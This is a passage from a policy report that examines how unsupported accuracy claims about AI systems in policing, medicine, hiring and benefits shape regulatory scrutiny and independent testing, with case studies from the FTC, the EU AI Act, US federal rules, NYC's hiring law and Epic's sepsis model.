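The FTC's rule covers only commercial practices. A vendor that advertises a system to police forces must have evidence for its claims, but the rule doesn't apply to a police chief who repeats those claims to a city council. Most of the claims in the British and Australian cases came from officials, so an identical rule in those countries would not have covered them. A legislature could close this gap by requiring public bodies to attach the supporting test to any accuracy figure they give it.

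Enforcement also comes late. IntelliVision's claims were online for about five years before the FTC acted. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's schools signed a $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was investigating the company. Correcting a claim may not change buyers' decisions. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes strong customer loyalty after the settlement. Some customers may have had good experiences with the scanners, but schools rarely learn about the knives a scanner misses.

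Companies may respond by claiming less. IPVM's *How Evolv's Marketing Slogans Deceived The Public Across 5 Years* (2024) traces the slogan on Evolv's home page from "End the active shooter and terrorist threat" in 2019 to "Incredibly Fast, Fully Touchless Security Screening" in 2021, and reports that the slogans became less deceptive as flaws came to light. However, the later slogan gives buyers no information about detection. Ferguson's approach discourages vague use of words such as "bias", which have a few testable meanings, but it has less effect on slogans that have no testable meaning.

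### Did the claims bring the scrutiny?

The five cases differ in what had become public before the authorities acted.

| Case | Known harm or exposure beforehand | Main evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | None in the published documents | NIST's test results |
| Workado | None in the published documents | The model developers' own test results |
| Pieces | None in the published documents | The state's review of the company's figures |
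| Evolv | A school stabbing and a leaked report | Missed weapons and the company's role in the tests |
| Rite Aid | Customers' complaints and a Reuters investigation in 2020 | The company's own alert records |

The cases against IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces are fairly good evidence that strong claims can attract scrutiny. Authorities pursued all three companies over what they had said, although no injury had been reported. By contrast, the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid did not name either of its vendors as a defendant, even though their technology produced thousands of false alerts. The vendors seem to have avoided being sued because they promised nothing.

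But false advertising cases always involve a claim, and nobody knows how many equally strong claims the FTC never examined. In Evolv's case, the claim gave the regulator a legal basis to act, but the stabbing and the leak more likely prompted it to do so. The authorities also relied mostly on documents and other people's tests. Without NIST's public results, the FTC could still have said that IntelliVision lacked evidence, but would have had little basis for saying that the error rates were unequal.

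In 1971 the FTC began demanding evidence from major advertisers simply because they had made a claim, sometimes in industry-wide "rounds" of demands to many companies making the same type of claim. It gave up the rounds in 1984 because they were costly and had produced little or no more enforcement than individual inquiries. They might work better for AI systems sold to police forces, since there are few vendors and their accuracy figures are easy to find. The agency could ask every company that advertises such a figure for the test behind it, without waiting for an injury or a leak.

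## Independent testing after deployment: what the law requires and what happens

A vendor can hold sound evidence for a claim on the day it makes it, and the system can still do worse once a police force or hospital starts using it. Laws usually respond by requiring "monitoring", but that word covers three different activities:

- Vendor monitoring: the company collects complaints and performance data about its own product.
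- Deployer records: the organisation using the system notes what happened after each alert or decision.
- Independent testing: someone outside both organisations measures how often the system is right and wrong in real use.

Vendor monitoring and deployer records help engineers find faults, but they are a poor check on a performance claim because whoever made the claim also decides what counts as an error. ShotSpotter's maker, for example, counted an alert as correct unless a customer disputed it.

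An independent tester needs access to the system or its records, a way to establish the right answer in each case (the "ground truth"), and the power to publish. The National Physical Laboratory found the bias in Britain's police database, but the data protection regulator didn't hear about it for more than a year.

Deployers most often neglect the requirement to sample cases that the system did not flag. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims, and investigators confirm fraud in 600 of them. The agency can report a precision of 60%, but it doesn't know how much fraud the model missed. If an auditor investigates 1,000 of the other 99,000 claims, chosen at random, and finds ten frauds, then the unflagged claims probably contain about 990, and the model caught only about 38% of the fraud. With a sample this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%, but even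 the top of that range would refute a claim that the model catches nearly all fraud.

A Microsoft representative told Canadian legislators that vendors should let third parties test their facial recognition systems and that police customers "shouldn't just take the word of the vendor", according to the record on openparliament.ca. Microsoft offered such tests through an online interface. These tests measure the algorithm but not the camera, so the representative also wanted customers to test the system where they use it.

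### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most of its duties on vendors. Vendors of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in biometrics, policing, hiring or access to benefits, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy, so stating only that a system is "97% accurate" would not be enough. This disclosure duty applies to the instructions and does not cover what a police chief tells a city council.

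Before selling the system, the vendor must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Vendors of most stand-alone systems do this assessment themselves. Biometric systems can require an outside assessor, but a vendor that follows the EU's official technical standards may do its own assessment instead. After the sale, the vendor must collect and analyse performance data, and the deployer must monitor the system in use. Neither duty covers sensitive operational data held by police, so a vendor may never learn how often its system made errors when police used it on the street.

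Public authorities can investigate a system, and a body that protects fundamental rights can request a technical test if the documents don't show whether someone broke the law. The Act therefore allows independent testing after deployment but does not make it routine.

These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that legislators separated the law from a larger package and rushed to pass it before the original deadline. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

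Systems already on the market get a further grace period, and the amendments clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. The law now also gives wider permission to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help testers, who often need such data to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

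### What US federal agencies must do

The rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It doesn't cover city or state police. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

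An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. If the agency can't inspect the system's inner workings, it can run its own cases through the system or send test data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results. An independent reviewer must read the impact assessment, but this person works for the same agency and need only have had no part in developing the system.

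| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | M-25-21 (high-impact uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor monitoring | Required | No direct duty on vendors |
| Deployer records | Required, except for sensitive police data | Required where feasible |
| Independent testing after deployment | Possible at an authority's request | Not required |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published an update.

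A completed form also doesn't prove that a system was tested. The inspector general for the IRS, the US tax agency, looked at five AI uses and found documents describing the testing for only one (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS staff said that they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. They may well have done the work, but without records an auditor can't tell whether the checks were good, poor or never done. The IRS promised to finish its impact assessments by November, seven months after the deadline.

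### When the deployer's own statement ends the checking

M-25-21 lets each agency decide whether its AI is high-impact, so an agency can avoid the testing rules by stating that the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses in this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since the Energy Department's two uses were general office assistants. But FedScoop also found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a justification.

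In August 2026 the government's personnel office went further and advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, explains that the office considers a decision justified by an official's review if the official independently examines the data and logic before adopting the AI's work. That is reasonable if officials actually do this review. An agency could check by counting how often officials depart from the AI's recommendations, but a low rate, such as once in 200 cases, could mean either that the AI is very good or that officials approve whatever it suggests. The agency would need a test to tell which.

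Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but must give written reasons, renew the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. Few agencies had used this power by April. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes an objection from Tom Bowman, a civil liberties lawyer, that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply to high-impact systems.

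The EU's law similarly lets a vendor conclude that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on when the exception applies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Under these rules, a deployer's or vendor's statement that a person makes the decision reduces scrutiny even if nobody is persuaded by it. This is the clearest case of a statement having that effect, although a claim that the system never errs would not exempt it from anything.

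### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the ratio doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people.

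In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city's enforcement of this law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's consumer protection department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were genuine, the department had caught about 6% of the violations. These possible violations don't show that any tool was biased.

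The department struggled most when employers had not disclosed that they used AI or had not posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Job applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. An employer could therefore attract less attention by saying nothing than by publishing an unflattering audit. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the comptroller also criticised the department for doing little to find violations on its own initiative, and that the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

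DiNapoli's auditors could estimate how much the department had missed by examining companies it had already looked at. The same method would work elsewhere. For example, an auditor can estimate how much fraud a model misses by sampling claims that the model did not flag.

### Medical devices that nobody had tested on patients

Medical regulators have been approving products and monitoring them afterwards for much longer. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may have had little clinical testing, so gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next.

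Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to official recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices generally. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

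A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold gap shrank once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences, such as whether the product was software alone or included hardware. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The intervals around both figures were wide enough that there may be no difference.

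Recalls are also an imperfect measure of faults, because someone has to notice a fault before it can lead to a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may have led these companies to launch too early, but hospitals may also use their products more and so find more of the faults. Both studies compare devices with and without evidence, so they can't show what further effect a strong claim has.

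### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

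In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and reported an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

Epic based its figure on sepsis cases identified from billing codes, while the researchers identified cases from clinical signs. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

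Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reported the first external test of that version across several health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time the vendor's figures held up.

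Most of the alerts were still wrong. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model scores patients every 15 minutes, and if each high score counts as a prediction that sepsis will begin within four hours, only 2% to 4% of those predictions are correct. To estimate how often its staff will respond to false alarms, a hospital needs to know which of these two measures a vendor is quoting.

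In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported the old model's failure, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, while 95 had the new one. The researchers in both studies were independent of Epic, but many worked for institutions that used its software, so the tests were not fully independent. Both studies were possible because hospitals keep records on every patient, including those the model missed, whereas police have no similar records of the people who walk past a camera.

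### How long the first outside check took

The table shows how long the main systems were in use before anyone outside the vendor checked their results.

| System and claim | In use from | First outside check | Who prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police live cameras: errors on about 1 in 1,000 faces | 2016 | 2019 | Academics, with the force's cooperation | 8 of 42 alerts confirmed correct |
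| Police National Database: right person returned in over 99% of searches (claimed in 2025) | 2014 | 2024, published in 2025 | Home Office | False positive rate of 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people |
| ShotSpotter in New York: 97% accurate | 2015 | 2024 | City comptroller | 13% of one month's alerts confirmed, 82% unresolved |
| PredPol: "twice as accurate" as veteran officers | By 2018 in Plainfield | 2023 | Journalists | Under 0.5% of predictions matched a reported crime |
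| Robodebt: "nothing wrong with it as designed" | 2015 | 2017, for one debt | A person who appealed | Averaged income could not establish a debt |
| MiDAS: automatic findings of fraud | 2013 | By 2017, by the agency itself | A lawsuit and a member of Congress | 93% of a first batch of 22,427 findings wrong |
| Epic's first sepsis model: AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 2018 | 2021 | University researchers | AUC of 0.63 |
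| Mobile Fortify: a match is "definitive" | 2025 | None published | | |

Several of these checks fell short of independent testing. New York's comptroller, for example, only recalculated police data. The waits for these checks ranged from two to ten years. New York was the only place where an oversight body started the check on its own initiative.

### Did the claims cause the delays?

The long delays after strong claims are consistent with the claims having discouraged testing, but the table is weak evidence that they did, because most of these systems became well known through their failures. Strong claims also tend to accompany other obstacles to testing. A deployer that calls its system faultless may also keep its records secret or answer to a regulator with no technical staff, either of which could explain the delay. Rite Aid is a useful comparison because its vendors promised nothing,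 yet it used facial recognition for about eight years without measuring false alerts.

Researchers could separate the effect of the claim from the effect of secrecy by giving inspectors files on fictional systems and randomly varying both the wording of the claim and whether the file includes the test report behind it. If inspectors treat a confident claim as a substitute for evidence, the wording should affect their decisions most when the report is missing. If the obstacle is secrecy instead, leaving out the report should change their decisions however the claim is worded.

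If inspectors would test half of the systems with bounded claims but only 35% of those with absolute claims, researchers would need about 170 decisions on each type of claim to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-four inspectors reading ten files each would make that many decisions, but the study would need somewhat more inspectors because one inspector's decisions are related. Inspectors who know they are in an experiment may be unusually careful, so an inspectorate could warn its staff that some files during the year would be fictional and then mix those files with real ones.

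Comparing real deployers would be more realistic but harder to interpret. Police forces in England and Wales search the same national database with the same algorithm, so differences in their claims about it can't reflect differences in the software. But there are only 43 territorial forces, so even if they split evenly between strong and modest claims, a study could reliably detect only a large gap in inspection rates, such as 70% against 30%.

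A larger comparison needs a complete list of systems, and official lists have gaps. Lawfare reports that US immigration enforcement ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, and 23 of them appeared in the public inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses in June 2025 were exempt from public reporting. Another state audit found in 2026 that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). If agencies are more likely to leave out the systems they are least willing to discuss, a study based on these lists would miss the cases that matter most.

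The EU's new deadline could also help researchers estimate how absolute claims affect testing. From December 2027, vendors of many high-risk systems will have to state the conditions behind their accuracy figures, so some will have to replace an absolute claim even though the system hasn't changed. Suppose that authorities test 10% of the systems with replaced claims in the year before the deadline and 25% in the year after, while testing of systems that already had bounded claims rises from 12% to 17%. The rise in the second group suggests that the new law increased testing by 5 points overall, which leaves 10 points as the estimated effect of dropping the absolute claim. This assumes that testing of the two groups would otherwise have risen equally, which researchers could partly check by comparing earlier years. They would have to start collecting inspection records before the deadline.
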